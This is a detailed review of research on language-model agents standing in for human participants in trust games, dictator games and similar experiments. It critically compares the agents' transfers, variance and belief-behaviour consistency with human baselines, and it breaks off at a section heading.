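# Language-Model Agents as Stand-ins for People in Trust Games, Bystander Dilemmas and Other Moral Experiments

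## What it takes for a language model to stand in for a person

Experiments in economics and psychology put people in a controlled situation, change one feature of it and record what they do. Since 2022, researchers have run many of the same experiments on large language models. They give the model a role, a situation and a set of allowed actions, then record its output as its choice. A model used this way is an LLM agent, and it becomes a surrogate when its answers replace a human participant's. Agents have played trust games, spent money to punish unfair players as outside observers, and faced simulated emergencies in which other people could also have helped.

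Whether a researcher can learn what people would do by running an experiment on agents depends largely on what the researcher wants to know. A rough likeness to human behavior may be enough to find out whether people send more money to a stranger who can pay them back. The agents have to match people much more closely to show how much more people send, or which of them would send nothing.

### Where the idea came from

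Three groups proposed simulated participants at about the same time. Horton, Filippas and Manning, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, last revised February 2026), call the simulated person *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Economists give *Homo economicus* resources, preferences and information and deduce what it would do. With a language model, they can describe the same things in ordinary words and observe how it responds. Lisa Argyle and colleagues, in *Out of One, Many* (2023), gave a model the demographic details of survey respondents and compared its answers with the real ones. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), simulated experiments on behaviour rather than surveys. They expected experiments to be the harder test because internet text is full of links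 between, say, religion and voting, while people's actions sometimes contradict their answers to questions.

Economists have long trusted what people do over what they say, so they have reason to worry that a language model learns from what people write. Horton and colleagues reply that much of this writing, such as reviews and accounts of negotiations, shows people reasoning about decisions or recording them. This reply is more convincing for shopping and haggling than for an anonymous, one-off gift of $10 to a stranger, which people rarely write about outside the research literature. An agent also has no real money to lose, unlike a participant in a laboratory.

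The most obvious advantages of language-model agents are their low cost and speed. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) analysed data from a trust game and a few other tasks, which an international survey programme had collected from 7,236 paid participants in six countries between 2017 and 2021. Horton and colleagues ran all five experiments in their paper on language-model agents in minutes, for a trivial sum. Agents also keep no memory of earlier runs unless the researcher supplies one, so the same agent can face every version of a question, whereas a person would soon notice what the experimenter was varying.

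Some experiments would be unethical to run on people. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, participants suffered severe strain when an experimenter ordered them to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Aher and colleagues simulated this study with language models. At each of 30 shock levels, the model wrote what the participant did next, a second prompt classified that text as a shock or a refusal, and a program added the experimenter's scripted reply. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the last switch, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's study, so the researchers also wrote a new obedience scenario. When an experiment may not be run on people, researchers cannot check the agents' answers against a human baseline, which is the result of the same or a similar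 experiment on people.

Horton and colleagues, who have a financial interest in a company that makes simulation software, recommend agents for pilot work, such as trying out wordings or searching for conditions worth testing. They hold that any finding about people still needs to be confirmed on people. They say no statistical procedure can guarantee in advance that agents will match people in a new setting, and they advise testing agents first where human results exist and then moving to closely related situations. They add that trained social scientists are poor at predicting the results of experiments, so an imperfect simulation may still be an improvement.

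### How a model becomes a participant

A language model computes a probability for each word that could come next in a text, and it writes by drawing words from those probabilities. Researchers make several decisions when they turn a model into a participant, and each can change the result.

The prompt explains the situation, often in much the same words a human participant would read. It usually also contains a persona, a description of the person the model should answer as. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. Aher and colleagues varied only the title and surname, combining "Mr." or "Ms." with 500 surnames to create 1,000 simulated participants. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*,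 turned the records of 522 real participants into personas that included each person's political affiliation and, where available, age, gender and education. Only this last design lets researchers compare an agent with the person it represents.

The model must also give answers that the experiment allows. In one of their games, Aher and colleagues ended the prompt with the words "Ms. Huang decides to" and read off the probabilities of "accept" and "reject". The validity rate is the share of probability that falls on permitted answers. They reworded their prompts until this rate was close to 1 before looking at the participants' choices, so that they could not tune the wording towards the result they hoped for. Xie and colleagues applied a similar check to sums of money, counting an answer as valid if the agent sent no more than it had. Invalid answers and refusals to take part drop out of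 the data. If they occur mostly in one version of an experiment, the remaining answers no longer give a fair comparison.

Researchers also choose whether the agent should reason before it answers. Xie and colleagues asked the agent to state its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming a sum of money. Hoq and Weninger had the agent answer with only a single whole number and no explanation.

The last setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draw is. If a model gives an answer probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* it draws that answer with a probability proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose that at temperature 1 "$5" has a probability of 90% and "$6" has 10%. At temperature 2 these become 75% and 25%. At 0.5 they become about 99% and 1%, and at 0 the model always answers "$5". Aher and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used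 temperature 1. Hoq and Weninger used 0, so any variation in their agents' answers had to come from the personas and the material the agents read.

People differ in their habits, beliefs and reasons, but repeated runs of a model differ only by chance, so 1,000 runs are not equivalent to 1,000 participants. Sometimes the runs do not differ at all. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a shop had acted fairly in raising the price of snow shovels after a storm. They combined six political personas with four price rises and ran each combination 100 times at temperature 1. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical. In an extreme case, Aher and colleagues put general-knowledge questions to participants simulated by ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most gave the exact melting point of aluminium.

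Raising the temperature is a poor way to make models' answers vary as people's do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, Teo (2026) tested models of the Qwen 2.5 family with up to 32 billion parameters. In one game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People average about 37, with guesses clustered at several points. The largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature, with almost no variation. In other cases, a higher temperature spread answers more widely around one kind of answer without adding the other kinds that people give. Mixing agents with different settings and prompts worked better, raising Teo's measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 in people.

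### The trust game and the dictator game

The trust game measures trust in money. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) devised it in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* as an investment game between two strangers, who each start with $10. The trustor sends the trustee some amount *N*, from nothing to the whole $10. The experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides what share *r* of the 3*N* to return.

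In one round, say, the trustor sends $4 and keeps $6. The trustee receives $12 and returns half of it, $6. The trustor ends with $12 and the trustee with $16, so both have gained. Had the trustee returned only a quarter, $3, the trustor would have ended with $9 and regretted the transfer. In general the trustor finishes with

10 − *N* + 3*rN* = 10 + *N*(3*r* − 1),

which is more than $10 only if *r* is above one third.

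A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, since the game ends there and the players stay anonymous. A trustor who cares only about money, and thinks the trustee does too, therefore sends nothing. Each ends up with $10, although the pair could have shared $40. Sending money makes sense if the trustor likes to give or expects reciprocity, the return of a benefit to someone who has given one.

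People do not play as selfishly as predicted. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a summary of the original study in an online handbook of experimental economics, reports results for 32 pairs of students. Thirty of the 32 trustors sent something, and the average was $5.16. Five sent all $10, and four sent only $1 or $2. Trustees varied even more. Of the 28 whose trustor sent more than $1, twelve gave back a dollar or nothing, and another twelve gave back more than the trustor had sent. Trustors lost about 50 cents on average, so trustees returned about 30% of what they received, just short of the third needed for trustors to break even.

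*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) provides a broader baseline, drawn from 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. According to figures that Kovacs and colleagues cite from this analysis, trustors sent 50% of their money on average, and trustees returned 37% of the money available to them. If the amount sent is tripled, a 37% return gives the trustor $1.11 for each dollar sent, so trusting a stranger roughly breaks even. Johnson and Mislin found that the amount sent depended significantly on whether experimenters paid at random and whether the other player was simulated, and that the size of the multiplier affected how much trustees returned. An agent experiment therefore needs a human baseline with the same rules.

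If trust hardly pays, people must send some of the money for other reasons, and the dictator game helps to separate these motives. In the version that matches the trust game, the first player again has $10 and sends *N*, and the other player receives 3*N*. The first player knows that the other player cannot return any money, so expected repayment cannot explain what people send. Xie and colleagues take their human baseline from a 2004 experiment by James Cox, where people sent $6.0 on average in the trust game and $3.6 in this dictator game. The difference of $2.4 can be attributed to expected reciprocity, while people would have sent the other $3.6, most of the transfer, without it.

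Many studies use a simpler dictator game, in which nobody triples the money and the recipient starts with nothing. In the six countries that Kovacs and colleagues studied, participants gave away 4.3 of 10 units in that game and sent 6 of 10 in the trust game. The difference between these figures would not isolate trust, because the games also differ in the tripling and the recipient's starting money.

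### Four levels of match

A researcher can claim that language-model agents match people in the direction of an effect, in its size, in the spread of answers, or in what a particular person does. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence.

Agents match in direction if a change in the situation moves them the same way as it moves people. Agents that send more in the trust game than in the matching dictator game pass this test, whether the difference is two dollars or two cents. That can be enough for a pilot study meant to identify which of several changes to test on people. Xie and colleagues coined the term behavioural alignment for the related idea that the same factors change the behaviour of agents and people, and that their behaviour develops similarly over time. This is separate from sharing values, and the definition does not specify how large the changes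 must be.

To compare sizes, one can divide the agents' effect by the human effect. If agents sent $1.2 more in the trust game than in the dictator game, and people sent $2.4 more, the ratio would be 0.5. Hoq and Weninger show that a model can match the direction of a human effect while getting its size badly wrong. Their participants rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and some also saw a credibility label from an AI system. People rated headlines that leaned towards their own side about 0.5 points higher than those that leaned the other way. The ratio of the model's gap to this human gap was 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.36 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and zero for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The labels shifted all three models' ratings in the same direction as people's, but they accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings and about 17% of the variation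 in Llama's. Someone using Llama to decide whether to introduce such labels would therefore have greatly overestimated their effect.

Agents can match people's average behavior and still differ from them in almost every other way. For example, ten people might send 0, 0, 2, 5, 5, 5, 8, 10, 10 and 10 dollars, while five agents send $5 and another five send $6. Both groups average $5.50, but two of the people send nothing and three send all $10, and no agent does either. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is about $3.75 for the people and $0.50 for the agents. Real trustors are much more like the ten people. In the sample of Kovacs and colleagues, 5% sent nothing, 40% sent exactly half and 28% sent all they had.

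The missing spread matters even to someone who cares only about averages. Horton and colleagues suggest using agents to work out how many participants a planned study needs. At the human spread above, a researcher needs about 220 people per version of the game to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a $1 difference between two versions. A researcher who used the agents' spread instead would calculate that four were enough. More runs would not reveal the mistake, because even a thousand would only estimate the model's average more precisely, to within about three cents, without adding any information about people.

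Human data can also understate how much people vary. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) compared 20 models with a human distribution adapted from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis. The distribution had a mean returned share of 0.372 and a standard deviation of 0.114. A meta-analysis uses the averages of whole experiments, which vary less than individual people do, so a model could fit this distribution well without producing any trustees who keep everything.

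Agents can match the distribution of human answers perfectly without predicting what each person would do. If we shuffled the ten human answers above and gave one to each of ten agents, each with the persona of one of the ten people, the two distributions would be identical, but the individual predictions would be no better than chance. A surrogate that fills in for someone who skipped a question or left a study early must predict that particular person's answers.

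The usual personas give a model little information for predicting how much a person will send. Kovacs and colleagues found that ten personal characteristics, including gender, age and education, together explained only 1.3% of the variation in how much people sent, so the best linear prediction from them would correlate with the actual amounts at only about 0.11. Agents whose transfers vary strongly with the persona's age or gender would therefore exaggerate differences that are very small in people. What a person gave in the dictator game explained 12.5%. For predicting individuals, a record of how someone behaved in a similar situation is therefore likely to help more in a prompt than a description of who they are.

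## Trust games played by language-model agents

Research on language-model agents in trust games builds largely on a paper by Xie and colleagues that compared the agents with people, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They ran six games with models ranging from the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that GPT-4 agents show "high behavioral alignment" with people.

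The 53 personas are short character sketches. Emily Johnson is an introverted 28-year-old software engineer in New York, and Jamal Thompson is a 32-year-old police officer in Los Angeles with a strong sense of justice. The prompt instructed the model to forget that it was an AI and answer as that person. The five sample personas in the paper are all capable and hard-working, and none is greedy or suspicious. This may have made the agents more generous.

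Because an agent that named a random sum between $1 and $10 would appear to trust its partner, the researchers also checked whether the sum fitted the beliefs, desires and intentions that the agent had written down first. One GPT-4 agent wrote about the goodness of humanity and sent all $10. Another, an analyst, wrote that it hoped for reciprocity but knew nothing about the other player, and sent $5. Almost all the models, apart from the smallest Llama 2, kept to the $10 limit, and their agents mostly sent something. Most GPT-4 agents sent more than the human average of $5.97, while one version of GPT-3.5 sent the least of all the models.

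The 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, one of the weakest models, was the most generous. Its agents sent nearly the same amount when the other player could not repay them, so their large transfers are poor evidence of trust.

### Whether agents expect repayment

In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 agents sent $6.9 in the trust game and $6.3 in the matching dictator game, where the recipient cannot send money back. People sent $6.0 and $3.6, respectively. The possibility of repayment raised transfers by $0.6 for the agents and $2.4 for people.

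The evidence for even this small effect is weak. The researchers report a one-tailed p-value of 0.05, so if repayment made no difference to GPT-4, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would still occur one time in twenty. A two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, would give about 0.10. They also ran the test on nine models. If none of the nine responded to repayment, the chance that at least one would reach 0.05 was 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. However, the test may have made a real effect harder to detect, because it treats the two sets of transfers as coming from unrelated players. If the same 53 personas played both games, as the design suggests, comparing each persona's two transfers would have removed some of the noise.

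The results for other models are hard to interpret. The paper describes the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as lacking the human tendency, yet its appendix reports a p-value of 0.03 for that model, lower than GPT-4's. These are consistent only if the test for Llama looked for a difference in the opposite direction.

The wording of the prompts may also have reduced the effect. In the trust-game prompt, the other player "can choose how much to return to you". The dictator prompt omits this clause but doesn't rule out a return, so an agent could have assumed that some money might come back. In the original trust game, the other player also starts with $10, but neither prompt includes this detail. An agent that wanted both players to end up equal in the dictator game would send $2.50 if it thought the other player had nothing, but would keep all its money if it thought the other player had $10.

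### Risk and the fear of betrayal

Trusting someone is risky, and people dislike some risks more than others. Xie and colleagues tested this with two games from a 2004 experiment by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser. In one of them, a trustor who declines to trust leaves both players with $10. If the trustor trusts and the trustee honours it, each gets $15. If the trustee betrays the trustor, the trustor gets $8 and the trustee $22. Let *p* be the probability that the trustee honours the trust. A trustor who counts only money should trust if

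15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) ≥ 10,

which simplifies to 7*p* ≥ 2, so *p* must be at least 2/7, or about 29%.

In the companion game, the sums are identical, but a chance device picks the outcome instead of the other player. The possible outcomes for both players are unchanged, so the threshold is the same for a trustor who cares only about money and for one who also cares how much the other player gets. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people nevertheless demand a higher probability when a person decides. The usual explanation is that being betrayed hurts beyond the money lost. If the trustor would pay *b* dollars to avoid that hurt, the threshold rises to (2 + *b*)/(7 + *b*). A trustor who would pay $3 needs a probability of 50% to trust a person but still only 29% to accept the chance device.

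Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each participant for the lowest probability at which they would trust. Xie and colleagues doubted that the models could handle this question, so they set the probability, *p*, at ten values from 0.1 to 1.0 and asked for a yes or no at each. They plotted the share of agents that trusted at each value. For people, this curve cannot fall as *p* rises, because anyone who would trust at 40% also counts as trusting at 50%. The agents answered separately at each value, so their curve could fall, which makes a steady rise a real result. The share rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the older text-davinci-003, and GPT-4's curves looked most like the human ones. The 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna showed no such rise.

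A rising curve shows that an agent responds to the odds, but an agent could do this by simple arithmetic. The police officer persona, for instance, declined at *p* = 0.1, where trusting earns $8.70 on average, and accepted at 0.9, where it earns $14.30. If GPT-4's agents feared betrayal, they would demand better odds from a person than from chance, but Xie and colleagues do not test for this difference between the two games. They also worded the question almost identically in both games, asking "Would you trust the other player?" even where the other player had no decision to make.

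Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, came closer to such a test with an adapted version of the same trust game. They trained one copy of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, reports and forum threads about AI-assistant users who mostly wanted to help others, and another copy on similar documents about users who mostly exploited others. They then gave each copy a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the trustor had received little back. The copy trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 when the record was attributed to a person and $7.19 when it was attributed to a random device. The copy trained on helpful users sent $4.3 to the person and $5.4 to the device.

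Both copies sent less to a person than to the chance device, as people do. OLMo 3.1, trained on the exploitative documents, also sent more to the device ($3.5) than to the person ($1.5). However, a trustor concerned with money would have sent almost nothing to either, since the record showed that sending lost money. Qwen sent the device $7.19, which looks more like a failure to apply the record to the device than a sensible preference for impersonal risk.

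### A person or a gamble

Two further games offer a choice between a sure $5 and a 46% chance of $10, with nothing otherwise. In one game the outcome of the risky option depends on whether another player repays the agent's trust, and in the other it is an ordinary gamble. The risky option is worth $4.60 on average, so a player who wants only money and does not enjoy risk should take the $5 in both games. In the human study that Xie and colleagues used, 54% of people trusted the other player, but only 29% took the gamble. GPT-4 agents trusted the other player in 72% of cases and took the gamble in 21%. Most of the other models also trusted the other player more often than they took the gamble.

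Involving another person raised risk-taking by 25 percentage points among people and by 51 points among GPT-4 agents. GPT-4 therefore understated one human effect by a factor of four and overstated this one by a factor of about two, so a researcher could not correct its results with a single multiplier.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to a preference for trusting people over relying on chance. Their prompts also allow a simpler explanation, that the agent likes to see others gain. The other player gets $10 or $20 if the agent trusts them and nothing if the agent keeps the sure $5, whereas the gamble can benefit only the agent.

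### Playing the game again and again

Trust between people develops over time, so Xie and colleagues also had pairs of agents play the trust game repeatedly, starting each round with a fresh $10. They ran 16 pairs with GPT-4 and 16 with GPT-3.5, and compared them with 16 human groups from a 2004 experiment by Cochard and colleagues. They saw three patterns in the human results. Trustees usually returned more than the trustor had sent. The share they returned changed by no more than 10% from one round to the next, except in the last round. The sums also did not fluctuate much between rounds.

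| Pattern | GPT-4 pairs | GPT-3.5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee returns more than the trustor sent | 87.5% (14 of 16) | 62.5% (10 of 16) |
| Returned share stays stable | 87.5% (14 of 16) | 56.25% (9 of 16) |
| Sums do not fluctuate often | 100% (16 of 16) | 43.75% (7 of 16) |

With so few pairs, the gap between 14 and 10 could easily be luck (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.22). The gap between 16 and 7 is much harder to explain by luck, so GPT-4 played more steadily than GPT-3.5.

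It is less clear whether GPT-4 played more like people, because a pair can show all three patterns without either agent learning anything about the other. This would happen if the trustor sent $5 every round and the trustee always returned $7.50. Some GPT-4 pairs did adapt. In one, the trustor noticed that its partner kept returning half and raised its transfer to $7 in the third round and $8 in the fourth. But the researchers do not report what percentage of the human groups showed each pattern, so GPT-4's 87.5% can't be compared with a human figure. They also redrew the human data from published graphs. Their prompts did not tell the agents how many rounds there would be, so the agents could not adjust their play near the end, when a trustee no longer gains from keeping the trustor's goodwill.

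*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports weaker agreement with human behavior for three models of the same period, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard. The models resembled people in their opening transfers, but not in their repayments or in how they adapted to the other player over several rounds.

A trustee that follows a fixed rule makes learning easier to measure. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models play ten rounds as trustor against a program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of what it received. Each round, the prompt included the number of rounds left, the average return so far and an instruction to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk. Several models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

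A trustor that sends nothing keeps $10 a round, or $100 over ten rounds. Sending everything to the program that returns half earns $15 a round, or $150 in total. When told to maximise profit, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini earned 67% of that $150 maximum, the same as a trustor that sends nothing. DeepSeek-R1 earned 90%. o1-mini's written reasoning treated the ten rounds as a single game against a selfish partner, while DeepSeek-R1's included the option of sending a small sum to see what came back.

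One word in the instructions could reverse this behaviour. When told to be helpful, o3-mini earned 98% of the maximum against the same program, which implies that it sent about $9.40 per round. When told to seek risk, it sent all its money every round to a program that never returned any, and finished with nothing. People send about half their money without being told what to want. A researcher who uses o3-mini as a stand-in for people has to supply a motive in the prompt, and may then be measuring little more than the effect of that motive.

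### Who the players are

Xie and colleagues next changed the description of the trustee. Calling the trustee a "female player" raised GPT-4's average transfer by $0.55, while "male player" lowered it by $0.21. Most of the other models also sent more to women. Amounts also differed by the trustee's race.

The p-value for GPT-4's repayment effect implies a standard error of roughly $0.36 for the difference between two of its averages. If the same figure applies here, the $0.21 drop for men could easily be noise. The $0.76 gap between women and men is about twice the standard error, so it is probably real but poorly measured. It is also larger than the $0.6 that GPT-4's agents added when repayment became possible. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* cites a meta-analysis that found women and men equally trustworthy as trustees, though men may send slightly more as trustors.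 A trustor who wanted to earn money would therefore have little reason to treat them differently.

Language models do not always favour women. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, compared five models, including GPT-5, with human participants in five everyday situations, such as lending to a business owner or leaving children with a babysitter. Some models consistently favoured men and older people as borrowers, while people's biases were weaker and less consistent. The models also reacted more strongly than people to descriptions of character. Describing a manager as highly competent rather than incompetent raised the models' ratings by 3.58 points on average, compared with 1.57 points for people.

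Most of the models that Xie and colleagues tested also sent more to a human than to another language model. The 33-billion-parameter Vicuna sent $0.40 more when told its partner was human and $0.84 less when told its partner was a language model. However, the prompts described the human as "a real person" and the language model as "a complicated LLM", and this wording may itself have made the language model seem less trustworthy.

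Telling agents "you must not trust the other player" lowered transfers in most models, by $1.26 in text-davinci-003, but few models sent more when told that they needed to trust. Xie and colleagues infer that trust is easier to undermine than to strengthen. In a model such as GPT-4, part of the difference may arise because agents already send $6.9 of their $10, so they can cut their transfers by up to $6.9 but raise them by only $3.1.

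Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, examined how the trustor's background affects the amount sent. Their simulation system, Light Society, builds personas from real people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on beliefs and living conditions, which had 96,125 records after cleaning. They ran the trust game with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. In both models, the amount sent rose with the agent's social class and education. With Gemini, agents aged 16 to 34 also sent more than those over 55.

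Guan and colleagues do not compare these trust-game results with human ones, and the available human data give the results little support. The personal characteristics that Kovacs and colleagues examined, including education, explained only 1.3% of the variation in what people sent, so education could have a small effect but not a strong one. The human data on age fit the agents' results even less well. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* cites a large experiment with a representative sample of Germans, in which men's trust rose and then fell with age while women's did not change. Neither pattern matches the agents' steady decline from young to old. The agents may instead reflect what people write about class, schooling and age, which need not match what people do with $10 in a trust game.

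Adding agents, like adding runs, does not solve this problem because it only makes the estimate of the model's own average for each age group more precise. Guan and colleagues report that the age gap became more pronounced as they added agents, and they present this as a scaling law that lets large simulations uncover hidden social patterns. But they advise treating their results as hypotheses to test on people, and they note that the amounts sent and returned varied from model to model even where the social gradients stayed the same.

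### How far the claim of alignment holds

Xie and colleagues have a reasonable case under their own definition of behavioural alignment, which does not require effects to match in size. GPT-4 agents changed their behaviour in the same direction as people when repayment became possible, when the odds improved and when a person replaced a gamble. Weaker models often failed these tests, so the tests were not trivial. The researchers published their prompts, reported the biases they found and acknowledged that the games simplify real life. The GPT-4 results would have helped anyone deciding which of these changes to try on people.

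They go further and suggest that GPT-4 can simulate human trust, including the reasoning behind it. Their human data come from separate experiments published between 2004 and 2012, so the comparison cannot show whether a persona predicts how a similar person would play.

The written reasons are even weaker evidence. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), which reports experiments on a related game about contributing to a common fund, argues that a model's stated reasoning does not reliably explain its choices. In this design, the model writes its reasons first and then continues the text with a sum. Any fluent writer would probably give a sum that fits the reasons. A researcher could test whether the reasons affect the sum by editing them, for example by replacing hope with suspicion, and checking whether the sum changes. Even if it did, that would not show that people send money for the same reasons.

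GPT-4's results also rest on one wording for each game. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) shows that relying on one wording is risky. The paper shares an author, James Evans, with the study by Xie and colleagues. It covers seven economic tasks, each written in 40 ways that changed the story but not the payoffs. The researchers fitted a simple formula that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs under some wordings, then applied it to a held-out wording. They compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted directly to that wording, on a scale where 0 means the two formulas predict equally well and 1 is the largest possible difference.

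Choices between lotteries scored 0.052 on average across four models, including GPT-4.1 nano and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The trust game scored 0.525, tied with the dictator game as the worst of the seven. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the trust-game score by only 0.044 on average and raised it for the smaller Llama. GPT-4 was not tested, but a $0.6 difference between two prompts is hard to interpret when changing only the story can alter behaviour this much.

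*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested more directly whether the same factors influence agents and people. It compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with 112 people in trust games with varying payoffs. GPT-4o trusted its partner and repaid trust much more often than people did. People's choices changed significantly when the payoffs changed, while GPT-4o's stayed nearly the same. Giving the model the exact instructions that the human participants had read made little difference.

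Newer models do not always match people more closely than older ones. In tests between November 2025 and January 2026, Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's expectations of repayment were closest to the human figures, while the newer GPT-5.2 expected trustees to return less. Training can also change how much an agent sends in the same game. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, OLMo 3.1 originally sent $2.3 to a stranger. It sent $3.4 after training on documents about helpful AI users and $1.1 after training on documents about exploitative ones. Researchers therefore need to recheck any match with human trust when a developer releases a new version of the model.

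## Whether agents' stated beliefs about trust match their choices

Before running a trust game on thousands of agents, a researcher could ask the model to predict how people will play. Someone studying age, for instance, could ask whether older people send more money, and run the simulation only if the answer looked sensible. This saves work only if the agents act as the model predicted. Comparing the predictions with the agents' choices requires no human data, so the two can match even if the agents behave unlike people. If they don't match, the model's description of people doesn't reliably predict how its agents will act.

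Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether stated beliefs match choices in three open models from 2024: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They use "belief" to mean a prediction the model writes when asked.

### Predictions about groups

The researchers took 50 personas with attributes such as age, education and political views, and added personality traits at random. They then asked each model about one attribute at a time, with three prompts. In the first, they asked it to rank the groups, such as four age bands, by how trusting they are, without mentioning a game. In the second, they asked for the same ranking but included the rules of the trust game. In the third, they asked how many dollars each group would send on average and how much the amounts would vary.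 Afterwards each persona played one round as trustor, and the researchers ranked the same groups by how much their agents had sent.

A rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree. It is 1 if they are the same and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives the median correlation over nine attributes.

| How the model stated its belief | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
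|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by trust, no rules given | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Ranking by trust, rules given | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollar estimates, rules given | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game did not improve the agreement between the agents' stated beliefs and their choices, and halved it for two models. Asking for dollar amounts gave better rankings only for Gemma and gave the worst rankings for the small Llama, although Mannekote and colleagues conclude that it improves rankings.

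These correlations are also coarse because some compare only two or three groups. US citizenship has two groups, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1, and with three groups a random order would give a correlation of 0.5 or higher half the time. Education has five levels, so its correlation is more informative, and it was negative for every model and every prompt. However, with 50 personas, each level has only about ten, so chance differences between the personas could have changed the order of the levels.

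The researchers also compared how much of the variation in transfers each attribute explained in the models' predictions and in the simulation. In one sample answer, a model predicted average transfers of $3.50 from extremely conservative people, $4.50 from slightly conservative people, $5.50 from slightly liberal people and $6.50 from extremely liberal people, with standard deviations from $1.50 to $2.50. The variance between these four averages is 1.25 and the average variance within the groups is about 4.15, so political views would explain 1.25/(1.25 + 4.15), or 23%, of the variation. In the human data of Kovacs and colleagues, ten personal characteristics together explained 1.3%.

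The differences in the agents' behavior were smaller than this. With dollar estimates, the predicted share for openness to experience was at least 54 percentage points higher than the simulated share in all three models. Estimates of size were much more accurate with rankings by trust.

### Feeding beliefs back into the prompt

A researcher might write a model's beliefs into the prompt if agents do not apply them unprompted. Mannekote and colleagues added statements such as that people aged 30 to 44 are more trusting than people aged 45 to 64. The median correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 in the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to almost zero in Gemma.

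To test a theory, a researcher would also want to give the agents beliefs that the model does not already hold. The researchers tried this by partly reordering each model's own rankings. Agents that followed the new rankings perfectly would have scored 1. When the new rankings still correlated at 0.80 with the old ones, the larger Llama scored 0.30, Gemma 0.08 and the smaller Llama −0.14. The Llama agents therefore followed added text that repeated the model's beliefs but mostly did not follow text that changed them. Telling such agents that older people are more generous would not reliably simulate a population in which they are.

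### Higher stakes

The same paper varied the trustor's starting money, partly to see whether the models had memorised something about the usual $10. With dollar estimates, the mean correlations were as follows.

| Model | $10 | $44 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.14 |

These figures are not evidence that the agents match people. The paper's caption labels them correlations with human trust behaviour, but the paper describes no human data, and its text presents them as another test of beliefs against simulated choices. Only the larger Llama's results are relatively stable, although the text describes most models' results that way.

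Another reason to give these correlations little weight is that the paper's figures are inconsistent. For the larger Llama and Gemma, it reports exactly the same correlations for all three ways of stating beliefs. For the larger Llama, the reported correlation is 0.60 each time, but the detailed results average 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 for the three prompts.

### Forecasting one persona's moves

To test predictions about individuals, Mannekote and colleagues had a model forecast what one persona would send in each of six rounds, then ran the rounds. The trustee followed a fixed rule that the model knew, returning at most $1, $3 or $5 per round. In most combinations of model and trustee, the average forecast error grew from the first round to the last. We can't tell from this design whether it grew because the model was forecasting further ahead or because people often change their play in the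 final round.

The sample forecasts suggest that poor arithmetic caused some of the mismatch between forecasts and play. Against the trustee that returns up to $5, the best move is to send $2 every round, because the trustee receives $6 and returns $5, which gives the sender a gain of $3. For a 25-year-old man from Arkansas, the model forecast transfers of $0, $3, $3, $0, $0 and $0. Its explanation for the $0 in the fourth round was that the game was almost over and no money had come back, although the trustee always returned money when it received any. A forecast based on such a mistake can differ from the agent's play just because the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

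### Stronger models are more consistent

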